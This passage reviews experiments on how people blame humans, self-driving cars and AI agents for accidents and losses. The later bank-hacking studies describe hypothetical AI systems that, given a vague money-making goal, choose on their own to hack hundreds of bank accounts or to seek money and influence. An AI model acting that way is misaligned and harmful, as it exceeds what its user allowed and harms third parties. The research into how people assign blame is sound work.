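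Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people often react to the harm first and then review the evidence in a way that favors blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to Malle and colleagues that judgments of blame and thoughts about causes and alternatives may influence each other as they develop. If so, people who already blame the robot may look harder for something it could have done differently. A correlation between blame and imagined alternatives therefore can't show which came first. Experiments that change only the alternative, as some of the billiard clips did, are more convincing.

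Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, tested a simplified path model on 2,647 people who read about a crash. Learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by about 12 points for a human driver and 6 for a self-driving car. People also blamed agents less when the agent couldn't have foreseen the crash or had tried to prevent it. But they blamed agents incapable of preventing it about 5 points more than capable ones, the opposite of what the path model predicts. Perhaps participants thought an incapable driver shouldn't have been on the road.

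### An experiment with shared driving

People and AI systems often work on a task together, each knowing things the other doesn't. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied this with a simulated commute. A human and an AI share a car on an 8-by-8 grid and must get from the bottom left corner to a workplace at the top right before time runs out.

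| Obstacle | What the human knows | What the AI knows |
|---|---|---|
| Road closures | Where they are | Nothing |
| Traffic spots | Where they are, but not which are congested | Where they are and which are congested |
| Accidents | Nothing | Nothing |

A congested spot holds the car up for ten steps. Both agents can see any obstacle in the squares around the car. The human can also learn from the AI's driving, since the AI may be avoiding traffic when it turns away from a short route.

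Either the human or the AI starts driving. At a random point, the AI asks the human to decide who should drive the rest of the way. In one example, the AI starts driving toward a road that it doesn't know is closed. The human, Jane, refuses to let it continue and takes over, but then comes upon an accident that neither of them knew about, and they arrive late.

The researchers used a computer model of both drivers to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Each driver tends to choose the direction that it expects to be fastest, given what it knows. The human tends to choose whichever driver seems more likely to arrive on time. The predicted responsibility of the human is

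r(human) = α₁ + α₂E + α₃C + α₄EC

E is how likely the human was to make the other decision, given what they knew. It is high when the decision they made looks like a mistake. C is the probability that they would have arrived on time with the other decision. The last term lets a better alternative count for more when the human should have seen it. The α's are weights fitted to participants' ratings.

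The formula for the AI is different:

r(AI) = β₁ + β₂DW + β₃[r(max) − r(human)]

D is 1 if the AI drove at all and 0 if it didn't. W is the probability that the human would have arrived on time without the AI's help. The last term is based on the assumption that people decide how responsible the human is first, and assign the AI more responsibility when they assign the human less.

Fifty people recruited online watched 16 trips that all failed. After each one, they rated how responsible the human and the AI were on separate scales from 0 to 100. The trips formed eight matched pairs. Within each pair, the drivers did the same things, but a traffic spot on the route not taken was clear in one trip and congested in the other, so the human's other decision would have succeeded in only one. The researchers flipped one grid in each pair to keep participants from noticing the match. Across pairs,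 they varied who drove first, whether the driver changed, and whether the human's decision was right given what the human knew.

### What the ratings followed

People held the human an average of 6.5 points more responsible when the other decision would have succeeded. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 13.8, so the effect could be zero or fairly large. The effect was about 7 points larger when the human had made the wrong decision, but that estimate is even less certain, with an interval from −5.7 to 22.9.

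The researchers also compared their formulas with a simpler one that used only the number of steps each agent had driven. The table shows how well each formula matched the average ratings for the 16 trips.

| Formula | Human: correlation | Human: typical error | AI: correlation | AI: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps driven | 0.38 | 13.0 | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| Steps driven and number of obstacles | 0.54 | 11.8 | not reported | not reported |
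| Counterfactual formula | 0.83 | 7.9 | 0.64 | 11.6 |

On average, people seemed to judge the human by what else the human could have done, and the AI by how much it had driven. But the result for the human looks different when the formula is broken into parts. The next table shows how much worse each part predicted ratings held back for testing, and how many of the 50 participants it fit best.

| What the formula uses | Loss in accuracy (standard error) | Participants it fit best |
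|---|---|---|
| E, C and their product | 0 | 3 |
| E and C | 2.4 (2.6) | 7 |
| E only | 5.0 (3.6) | 11 |
| The product of E and C only | 27.5 (8.0) | 5 |
| Steps driven | 46.3 (11.1) | 21 |
| C only | 54.8 (10.5) | 3 |

E alone did almost as well as the full formula, while C alone did worst. So the ratings of the human depended mostly on whether the decision was sensible given what the human knew, and much less on whether the other decision would have worked. This result is closer to the path model, in which people ask what an agent could have foreseen, than to the billiard experiments.

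Participants also differed a lot. For 21 of the 50, the number of steps driven was the best single predictor of their ratings of the *human's* responsibility. Each participant rated the human only 16 times, which favors simple formulas, but the contrast between human and AI is clearly weaker in individual ratings than in the averages.

### Why the AI's ratings followed its driving

One explanation is that people see the AI as a machine and don't ask what it could have decided. They might treat it more like the billiard ball, which they hold responsible for how it contributed even when the outcome would have been the same without it. But Stojilović and colleagues found that when people blamed agents, including self-driving cars, they considered whether the outcome was foreseeable and whether the agent had tried to prevent it. So people are at least willing to consider these factors when a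 story about a machine mentions them.

The AI's role is another possible explanation. The human made the one big decision in each trip, while the AI only asked who should drive. A human navigator who could take the wheel only with Jane's permission might get the same kind of ratings. The matched pairs also changed what would have happened if the *human* had decided differently, and the researchers didn't design any pair to change only whether the AI could have done better.

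The poor fit for the AI may also be partly due to its formula. The product of D and W is 0 when the AI never drove, and close to 0 when the AI drove the whole way but the human would have been late without it. Unless the human's responsibility differs, the formula predicts nearly the same rating for both AIs. People would probably assign more responsibility to the AI that drove, which a formula that counts steps easily captures.

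This could explain much of the gap. If the eight pairs covered every combination of the three factors, the AI never drove in four of the 16 trips. A formula could get a high correlation largely by predicting low ratings for those four. The AI's formula also has no equivalent of E, so it can't represent someone who thinks the AI should have chosen a different street.

The experiment therefore shows that people don't judge an AI assistant mainly by imagining the trip without it, but they may still consider what the assistant could have done differently.

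Some later studies have design features that could help settle this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) includes the human partner that the driving experiment lacked. To test whether people take more responsibility when their partner is an AI, participants were asked to imagine assessing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system, and then to rate their own responsibility for a bad outcome. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, compared people who made a decision with an AI and people who only observed one, for both good and bad outcomes. In the bank-hacking scenario of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, researchers asked participants how likely the loss would have been without each agent's contribution, instead of estimating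 this with a computer model.

A more direct test would keep the same grid and swap the roles, so that the AI decides who drives and the human assists. If people then judged the AI by whether its decision was sensible, the original difference would have come from the AI's role. If they still judged it by how far it had driven, they would probably be treating it differently because it is a machine.

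## Do people expect more of a machine than of a human?

To find out whether people hold machines to a different standard, researchers have to put a machine and a human in the same role. Most have used self-driving cars. Some participants read about an accident with a human driving, others read the same story with a computer driving, and everyone rates how much the driver is to blame. If people imagine better alternatives for a machine than for a human, they should blame the computer more, even though both drivers did the same thing.

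### How much more people blame the car

In the largest of these experiments, Stojilović and colleagues tested the path model of blame using a crash at a busy intersection. Participants first rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100 before learning any details about how the crash happened. They gave a self-driving car 64.0 on average and a human taxi driver 59.8. Once they learned the details, such as whether the driver had crashed on purpose, average blame rose to 72.9 and the difference between the car and the human disappeared. The experiment had enough participants to detect a four-point gap if one had remained. The car's extra blame therefore seems to have come from what people assumed when they knew little about the crash.

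Other studies described the accident more fully from the start and still found a gap. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used stories about mistakes that were easy or hard to avoid. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) used six emergencies, such as a child running out between parked cars. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) described cars that crossed the center line. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) gave hypothetical court cases to 967 judges.

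The table shows each result as the difference between the average ratings of the car and the human, in standard deviations. A positive number means people blamed the car more. All rows except the first two are rough conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection crash, before details | 2,647 | 0.16 |
| Intersection crash, after details | 2,647 | About 0 |
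| Easy and hard mistakes, first study | 198 | 0.35 |
| Easy and hard mistakes, second study | 317 | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| Five of the six emergencies | 206 | 0.39 |
| The sixth emergency | 206 | −0.36 |
| Crossing the line legally | 129 | 0.35 (p = 0.052) |
| Crossing the line illegally | 152 | 0.37 |
| Refusing to cross the line | 171 | 0.39 |
| Judges dividing up fault | 518 | 0.37 |

With a gap of 0.35, if we randomly picked one person who judged the car and one who judged the human, the first would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Most of these experiments also averaged each person's ratings over several stories, which reduces noise and makes the gap look larger than it would for a single accident. So the difference is small, though it usually goes in the same direction.

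Suppose a delivery robot and a human courier each take the ridge track and knock down a walker. People who blame the robot more may assume that it has better sensors and faster reactions, and so could have avoided the walker when the courier couldn't. Or they may find it easier to imagine the robot with one more sensor or a corrected line of code than to imagine the courier as a more attentive person. Or they may dislike machines and judge them harshly whatever they do.

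### What people think a car can do

The best evidence that blame depends on assumed ability comes from an emergency in which people blamed the human more. Zhang and colleagues told participants that the driver was either an advanced computer system or an experienced human, each with an impeccable safety record. In five of the six scenarios, people blamed the self-driving car more if the accident did some damage. The exception was a scenario in which a vehicle was passing a stopped bus when pedestrians stepped out from in front of the bus. The researchers suggested that an attentive human would know that people who get off a bus often cross the road, and would slow down before seeing anyone. The other emergencies came without warning, so avoiding an accident depended on quick reactions, which people expect of machines.

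The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so they tested it on another 200 people. They wrote four new scenarios, each in two versions, with and without a hint of danger. For example, a pedestrian on the edge of the pavement faced the road or faced away from it, two people were quarreling or chatting pleasantly, and the vehicle was passing a bus or a lorry. People blamed the human more when there was a hint of danger and the car more when there wasn't. The effect was small (p = 0.032), and the researchers tested only whether the gap in blame changed between the two versions, not whether it was reliable in each. Still, a general dislike of machines doesn't explain the change, because people who dislike self-driving cars should dislike them as much next to a bus as next to a lorry.

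When people give preference labels, believing that an agent drives well can lead them to rate its risky route more favorably. The same belief can make them judge the agent more harshly after an accident, because they think it could have done more.

Franklin and colleagues didn't find a similar pattern, though they had predicted that people would blame cars less for mistakes in unfamiliar situations, which machines often handle badly, and more in situations that call for fast calculation. In their second study, 317 people read five stories in a simple, novel or complex version. For example, a driver fails to stop at a clearly visible stop sign, at one that reads "TOP" with the S scratched off, or at one in thick fog. Average blame was 73 out of 100 for the simple versions, 61 for the novel ones and 47 for the complex ones, so people took into account how hard each mistake was to avoid. But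 they blamed cars more than humans in both the novel and the complex versions. The result for the simple versions was unclear.

Participants also rated the same situations as more difficult when a machine was driving, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They agreed slightly more strongly that they had seen the machine's mistake coming (5.35 against 5.02 for a human's, on a seven-point scale). Franklin and colleagues take this last result as evidence against the idea that people assume machines are more able. They suggest that people may think machines drive worse than humans and still hold them to a higher standard.

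The question about seeing the mistake coming is weak evidence, since participants answered it after reading five stories in which the driver always made a mistake. The difficulty ratings are stronger evidence against the idea that people assume machines are better drivers. If they did, they should have rated the same situations as easier for a machine than for a human.

Zhang and colleagues reply that "difficulty" covers too many things. Avoiding a deer two meters ahead takes a fast reaction, while dealing with a damaged sign takes understanding, so an average over several stories could hide opposite effects. The results for individual stories partly support them. The gap in blame was statistically significant in only two of the five stories. In one, the driver swerves to avoid an animal and hits a lamppost, which fits the idea that people expect machines to react quickly and precisely. The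 other fits less well. The driver stops behind a broken-down car and makes a passenger late for a meeting, but has plenty of time and mainly needs judgment, which people supposedly expect more of humans.

### Cars that cross the line

Norm theory gives another reason to expect more blame for machines. Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that people think of machines as rule-followers. A self-driving car that breaks a traffic rule should therefore seem more abnormal than a human driver who does the same, and people should find it easier to imagine the car staying in its lane. If so, they should blame the car more than a human when it leaves its lane and has an accident, but less than a human when it obeys the rule and has an accident anyway.

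The researchers wrote nine traffic situations. Some were emergencies, such as a deer in the road, and others were less urgent, such as an ambulance that needed room to pass. Participants rated blame from 0 to 10.

| What the driver did | Who got more blame |
|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line, which is legal if it is safe | The car in emergencies, no reliable difference otherwise |
| Crossed double solid lines, which is illegal | The car (4.54 against 3.86) |
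| Stayed in its lane | The car (by roughly 0.6 points) |

The prediction held for the illegal crossing but failed for staying in the lane. The published averages for staying in the lane are 3.86 for the car and 2.83 for the human, a gap of about one point. These averages are too high to fit the same experiment's averages for good and bad outcomes, 1.52 and 3.54. The figure of 0.6 comes from the test statistics instead, but either way, people blamed the car more.

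So people blamed the car more than the human both for breaking the rule and for following it. Norm theory could explain both results if people see any accident by a machine as abnormal, but the researchers tested a different hypothesis. This explanation is also hard to separate from assumed ability, because anyone who finds it strange for a machine to crash presumably thinks it could have avoided crashing.

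The stories also made it hard to test whether people imagine alternatives more easily for a machine. Each story ended by telling participants what would have happened if the driver had made the other choice. After a collision, for example, they read how things could have turned out better. Participants were therefore given the same alternative whether the driver was a human or a machine. People tend to use an alternative that the story supplies, as they did with the gambler in Byrne's review. The extra blame for the car may have come from something else, or participants may have imagined further alternatives, such as the car crossing the line more slowly.

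Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a legal maneuver by how well the driver carries it out and an illegal one by whether the driver should have tried it. That would explain why urgency affected the gap only for legal crossings. But they tested the two kinds of crossing in separate experiments with different participants, and they proposed the explanation afterward.

### Trying to prevent the crash

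Stojilović and colleagues added a factor they call prevention effort to the path model, which is whether the driver tried to avoid the crash. They reasoned that a driver who tries to prevent a crash must have foreseen it and been able to do something about it, so people can infer both from the attempt.

Of the facts that matter for an accidental crash, whether the driver tried to prevent it had the largest effect on blame. It accounted for 3.3% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 2.0% for whether the crash was foreseeable and 1.1% for the driver's capability. In all 14 combinations of facts that drew the most blame, the driver had not tried to prevent the crash. Trying to prevent the crash reduced blame more when it was unforeseeable, and more when the person was a good driver.

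Trying to prevent the crash affected ratings in much the same way for cars and humans. The lowest rating, 42.8, went to a capable human who neither wanted nor intended the crash, couldn't have foreseen it and tried to prevent it. A self-driving car described the same way got 51.6. Only 40 and 45 people rated these two cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

When a car was driving, people also blamed others much more.

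| Who else was to blame | Self-driving car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Programmer | 70.9 | — |
| Manufacturer | 65.7 | — |
| Driving instructor | — | 21.1 |
| Injured driver of the other car | 26.3 | 20.9 |

The gap for the company was 1.05 standard deviations, more than six times the initial gap for the driver. We would expect this if people found it easy to imagine a fix. They could imagine a programmer writing better code, but few would think that a different driving lesson years ago would have prevented the crash. But participants may just have reasoned that programmers control what a car does and instructors don't control what a taxi driver does. The researchers didn't ask participants what the programmer should have changed.

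People may also have a good reason to look for ways to fix a machine. Zhang and colleagues point out that people tend to see one car's mistake as a trait of the whole fleet, since the other cars probably run the same program. Correcting that program could prevent the same accident in thousands of cars, whereas a lesson one taxi driver learns mostly helps that driver.

### Judges and the dislike of machines

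Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges share the public's suspicion of self-driving cars. In their first study, a taxi driven by either a computer or a person hits a jaywalking pedestrian who has just glanced at her phone. A flash of light off a mirrored building has fooled the car's sensors or the driver's eyes. The judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates.

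On average, the judges assigned 52% of the fault to the taxi company when the car was driving itself and 43% when a human was driving. This difference could decide the case, because the pedestrian gets nothing if she is more at fault than the company. In the self-driving case, 67% of the judges assigned the company at least half of the fault, compared with 51% in the human case.

Equal accident rates make the assumption that machines are more capable a less likely explanation, but don't rule it out. Someone could accept that self-driving cars and human drivers crash equally often and still think that glare shouldn't fool a car's sensors.

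In the second study, the company had already accepted liability, and 436 judges were asked only how much to award for pain and suffering. About a fifth gave no answer. The others awarded an average of $330,000 to a man hit by a self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the same injuries when a human was driving. A few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each case. But 6% of judges awarded nothing in the self-driving case, compared with 13% in the human case, and the overall difference was reliable in an analysis that allowed for the uneven data (p = 0.007).

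How well the taxi could have driven shouldn't affect the compensation for an identical injury, so the higher award looks more like dislike of the machine than higher expectations of it. Rachlinski and Wistrich favor that reading but mention others. Human drivers often brake at the last moment, so judges may have assumed that the self-driving taxi hit the man harder. Or they may have used the award to punish a company they thought was more at fault, in which case their assumptions about the taxi's ability could still explain both results.

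The judges' treatment of human drivers makes it less certain that they particularly dislike machines. Some judges read about a human driver named Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie, and on average they assigned Brad 39% of the fault, DeShawn 43% and Bonnie 47%. The differences among the three names weren't reliable, but neither was the difference between Bonnie and the self-driving car. Some of the harshness toward the car could therefore come from a stereotype about who drives well, of the kind that may also have affected judgments of Bonnie.

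Research on people's attitudes also counts against dislike as an explanation for blame. In the experiment with the six emergencies, people's earlier attitudes towards self-driving cars strongly predicted their trust in the car after the accident (correlations of 0.50 to 0.62) but hardly predicted blame (−0.05 to 0.13). The three experiments on crossing the line also found no significant link between earlier attitudes and blame. Franklin and colleagues found that people with more trust in self-driving cars blamed them slightly more, as we would expect if they felt let down. These samples were too small to rule out a weak link, though, and a dislike that nearly everyone shared wouldn't show up in a correlation.

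### When the machine gets less blame

Some research seems to show that people are more lenient toward machines. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jamy Li and others in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for injuring pedestrians. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the same study as evidence of harsher judgment, because participants held the manufacturer and the government more responsible when a self-driving car was at fault. Both descriptions could be right if people shift blame from the car to those behind it. They would then seem lenient when asked about the car and harsh when asked about the manufacturer.

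Do people mean the same thing when they blame a car as when they blame a person? Stojilović and colleagues cite work by Stuart and Kneer as evidence that most people mean it literally when they blame AI, but think self-driving cars need a separate study in which researchers would ask participants to explain their reasoning.

People may also think a machine *should* act differently from a human. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. The ease of imagining an alternative doesn't explain this well, because people usually find it easier to imagine undoing an action than a failure to act. Participants seem to have thought that the robot had more of a duty to act. However, Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a later study in which people were more likely to call it moral for a human than for a self-driving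 car to swerve and kill one person to save five.

### Asking people what they imagined

None of the five papers on self-driving cars reports which alternatives participants had in mind. Zhang and colleagues infer them from the blame ratings in both of their papers, and acknowledge this as a limitation in the 2026 one. Stojilović and colleagues varied the facts of the crash, and Rachlinski and Wistrich recorded only percentages and dollar amounts. Franklin and colleagues came closest, asking in their first study what the driver could have done differently, but they asked only to get ideas for later research and didn't report the answers. By contrast, the researchers who studied billiard balls and players choosing between two paths did ask people what would have happened otherwise.

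The case of the robot and the courier who each knock down a walker could be turned into an experiment that separates the explanations:

1. Some participants write down whatever comes to mind about the accident before anyone mentions blame. The researchers count the changes they imagine to the driver's behavior and to its design or training. Other participants only rate blame, because writing down thoughts could itself affect the ratings.
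2. Some participants learn that the robot and the courier would each avoid 30 out of 100 accidents exactly like this one. This is more specific than the overall accident rates that the judges read about.
3. Some participants read about a single alternative, the same for both, such as slowing down before the bend. They also learn that nothing else would have helped.
4. Everyone answers questions about their attitudes toward robots and couriers a week earlier, and sets compensation for the walker as well as rating blame.

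If assumed ability explains the extra blame, it should disappear when people learn that the robot and the courier are equally able to avoid the accident. If people find it easier to imagine a fix for a machine, they should write down more changes to the robot than to the courier, and the gap in blame should shrink when everyone is given the same single alternative. If people dislike machines, the gap should remain in both cases, be largest among those who already disliked robots, and appear in the compensation too.

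The experiment should also include an accident that people think a human would be better at foreseeing, like the one with the bus. People should then blame the courier more if blame depends on assumed ability, but still blame the robot more if it depends on dislike.

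## How blame moves when a human could have stepped in

In the experiments on self-driving cars, people mostly judged a single driver, either a human or a machine. But many AI agents work under human supervision. If the delivery robot knocks down a walker on the ridge track, the robot could have braked, a remote operator could have braked for it, and the company could have kept it off the track. Any of the three could have prevented the collision, so people have to decide whose failure to act counts most.

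### Two drivers in one car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a primary driver drives and a secondary driver watches, stepping in if the primary driver makes a mistake. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human watches. Toyota's Guardian reverses these roles.

Participants read about two ways such a car could kill a pedestrian. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course, but the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the primary driver is on course to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing.

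After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had swerved. In the first experiment, they rated the driver who made the mistake 64 points higher than the other driver on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

When one driver makes a mistake and the other fails to intervene, both have erred, and either could have saved the pedestrian without the other's help. The case resembles that of the robot and the operator who each have a brake, when either brake would have been enough. The death depended equally on both drivers, but people blamed the human driver more than the automated one.

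| Experiment | People | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| Shared cars and single-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Stories written like newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| The same articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference was statistically significant every time, but its size varied a lot. The last experiment, which is the best guide to American opinion, found a difference of less than three points.

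People didn't consistently blame the secondary driver more than the primary driver, even though the secondary driver had the last chance to act and people tend to imagine the most recent event going differently. The secondary driver got 6.8 points less blame in the second experiment and 1.7 points more in the third, with no reliable difference in the last two.

The machine also got less blame when it shared the car with a human. In the second experiment, a machine that drove into a pedestrian got a blame score of 75.6 when it was the only driver and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching. The machine drove the same way in both cases, so participants seem to have partly excused it because the human could have stepped in.

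Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers. After a man died in a 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, a rumor spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it. The researchers recommend that regulators, rather than courts, set safety standards. The 16-point reduction in blame for the machine supports their concern better than the small gap between human and machine in the national sample.

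These results are compatible with the finding that people blame a self-driving car slightly more than a human driver, because those studies compared drivers who were each in sole control. The human's role as a supervisor may also matter. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently, neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

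### A manual mode that nobody used

In the two-driver cars, the human's job was to drive or watch. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) asked whether people blame a human who only had the option of taking over.

In the researchers' first experiment, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more (Dinerstein, 2024, summarizing the research in *The Illusion of Control*). Most wanted the manual mode, even though they had read that the computer drove better than people do.

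In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen to let it drive itself. Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They also held the manufacturer less liable in that version, but still more liable than the owner in both. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, a program that reads X-rays and a program that invests money.

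The last experiment tested two explanations for how a manual mode might affect blame. In it, 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injured a child. The researchers varied whether the car had a manual mode, and whether its computer was as likely as a human to make a mistake or less likely. They then measured two possible mediators: how much participants thought the human had caused the accident, and how much they thought the human could have changed the outcome.

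The manual mode increased both beliefs, and both were associated with more blame. So imagining what the human could have done may be part of the explanation, but the experiment can't show how large a part. The researchers varied the manual mode but only measured the beliefs, so blame may have shaped the beliefs instead, as Alicke's theory predicts.

Arnestad and colleagues conclude that a manual mode increases blame even when the person has no time or ability to use it. Dinerstein quotes their suggestion that people think the human could have done better at that moment, even if the computer is safer in general.

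That thought can be correct without being a good reason for blame. Suppose a computer driver crashes in 10 out of 1,000 dangerous situations and the car's owner would crash in 30. If their failures are unrelated, the owner would have avoided about 97% of the computer's crashes, so after almost any crash we could truthfully say that it would not have happened with the owner driving. But an owner who always drove would have three times as many crashes. Letting the computer drive was the right decision, with zero regret in the terms of the preference models.

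People also hold a car's occupant responsible when the car has no manual mode. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, in which a vehicle injured a pedestrian while its occupant had no control over it. Participants held the owner of a driverless car and the passenger in a driverless taxi more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. They expected the occupants of driverless cars to foresee what could happen, though they didn't think these occupants had more control. That expectation is a questionable basis for blame, because passengers in ordinary taxis can also foresee that they might crash.

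### Drivers who had little chance to react

A car that usually drives itself but needs a human to watch it is a harder case. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, had 250 licensed drivers read about Robyn, whose car drives itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encounters a situation it can't handle and prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes.

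Each participant read one of five versions. Robyn was paying full attention, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. The distraction was either deliberate, such as looking for a podcast, or unintentional, such as daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how well Robyn could have taken over, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. By a rough calculation from the published model, they rated Robyn's ability to avoid the crash about 35 points lower out of 100 when Robyn was distracted. But people who thought Robyn was less able to avoid the crash didn't hold Robyn less responsible, and they didn't shift responsibility to anyone else. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below Robyn's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below Robyn's.

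Some of this blame is reasonable. A driver who looks for a podcast instead of watching the road has caused their own inability to react, so we can blame them for that earlier choice. Lawyers apply a similar principle to drunk drivers, who can't excuse a crash by saying they were too drunk to steer. Daydreaming is harder to blame on an earlier choice, because people often don't notice when their minds start to wander. Yet participants held Robyn about equally responsible in both cases.

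Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should match what a driver can do. They note that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. Many participants reasoned that Robyn had agreed to watch the car and should have done so. That is a good argument if people can do the job, but an instruction in the manufacturer's manual doesn't make them able to do it.

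The researchers never told participants how hard such supervision is, so the study didn't test how they would respond to this objection. Most participants had rarely or never used a partly automated car. The researchers also asked how "responsible" each party was, a word that can refer to a person's job as well as to blame. Researchers could run a stronger test by telling participants that even a fully attentive driver would have had too little time.

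Participants held Robyn much more responsible than the manufacturer, but held the owner of the car with a manual mode less responsible than the manufacturer. Both could take over, but only Robyn was supposed to be watching. The two studies used different questions and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the duty to watch matters more than being able to take over.

### An AI agent that robs a bank

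Unlike drivers, who know what their cars are supposed to be doing, people who give an AI agent a task may not know how it will carry the task out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five studies of this situation. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI system to make money quickly, and the system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts.

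Besides cause and blame, participants rated how well each party could have foreseen the loss and how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. In the first study, participants blamed the AI more than Henry, and they thought the loss would have been less likely without the AI's contribution (16 out of 100) than without Henry's (38).

The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the low-agency condition, Henry told the AI to hack the bank. In the medium-agency condition, he asked it only to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the high-agency condition, he mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided on its own to seek money and influence.

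| AI agency | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI | Likelihood of loss without Henry | Likelihood of loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.7 | 47.4 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Medium | 49.7 | 73.7 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| High | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.3 | 29.1 |

With low agency, people blamed Henry 39 points more than the AI, but they thought the loss depended on each of them about equally. The likelihood ratings differed by about two points, which was not statistically significant. With only about 54 people in this group, the true difference could be somewhat larger, up to about 11 points by a rough calculation. How much people think an outcome depended on someone therefore can't alone explain how much they blame them.

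This makes sense, because the hack needed both an order and something to carry it out. Removing either would have prevented the loss, so the but-for test doesn't distinguish between them. People must have used something else, and they had other reasons to blame Henry. He chose both the goal and the crime, and the story called him "malicious".

Participants may still have been thinking about alternatives. The researchers asked what would have happened without the AI's contribution, not whether the AI could have refused. Participants may have thought that Henry was free not to give the order but that the AI could hardly have disobeyed it.

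The loan experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* offer some support for this explanation. Nobody could tell which team member had caused the bad decision, but participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically accounted for some of the effect. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it separately, so this evidence has the same weakness as the mediators in the manual-mode study.

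There may also be a limit to how much autonomy matters. In the bank-hacking study, people judged the AI almost the same whether it had decided only to commit the crime or had also chosen the goal the crime served.

### Swapping the human and the AI

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles. The AI either told Henry to hack the bank or asked him only to make money and let him choose the method. The table combines these results with those of the second study to compare the blame for a human and an AI in the same role.

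| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Carries out the order | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Decides to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every role. The gap was largest for carrying out an order, which fits the idea that people think a human could have refused. People also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party. Those ratings didn't differ reliably between a human and an AI in the same role, so how much the loss depended on each party can't explain the gaps in blame either.

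The comparison is imperfect because the two studies recruited participants separately instead of assigning them at random. The swapped stories were also stranger. For example, the AI wanted the money to launch its own political campaign. But small differences between the groups are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

### Adding a developer

In the fourth study, the developer could also have prevented the loss. In the low-agency version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer hadn't tested the system enough to find the problem. Henry also left the system running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it.

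| Party | Blame, low agency | Likelihood of loss without it | Blame, medium agency | Likelihood of loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 87.5 | 58.8 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| AI | 49.2 | 23.8 | 68.5 | 18.7 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 28.7 | 82.2 | 27.5 |

Dependence explains the low-agency results even less well than those of the second study. Participants thought the loss would probably have happened without Henry, but they still blamed him the most. Perhaps they assumed that someone else would have misused a system that the developer knew to be dangerous. But participants in the second study, where Henry gave the same order, rated the likelihood of the loss without him at only 24. Such a large difference could also mean that participants understood the question differently once the story included a developer.

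People blamed the developer about as much for failing to test the system as for ignoring the test results. This makes sense if developers have a duty to find out what their systems can do. Without that duty, a company could avoid blame by not testing.

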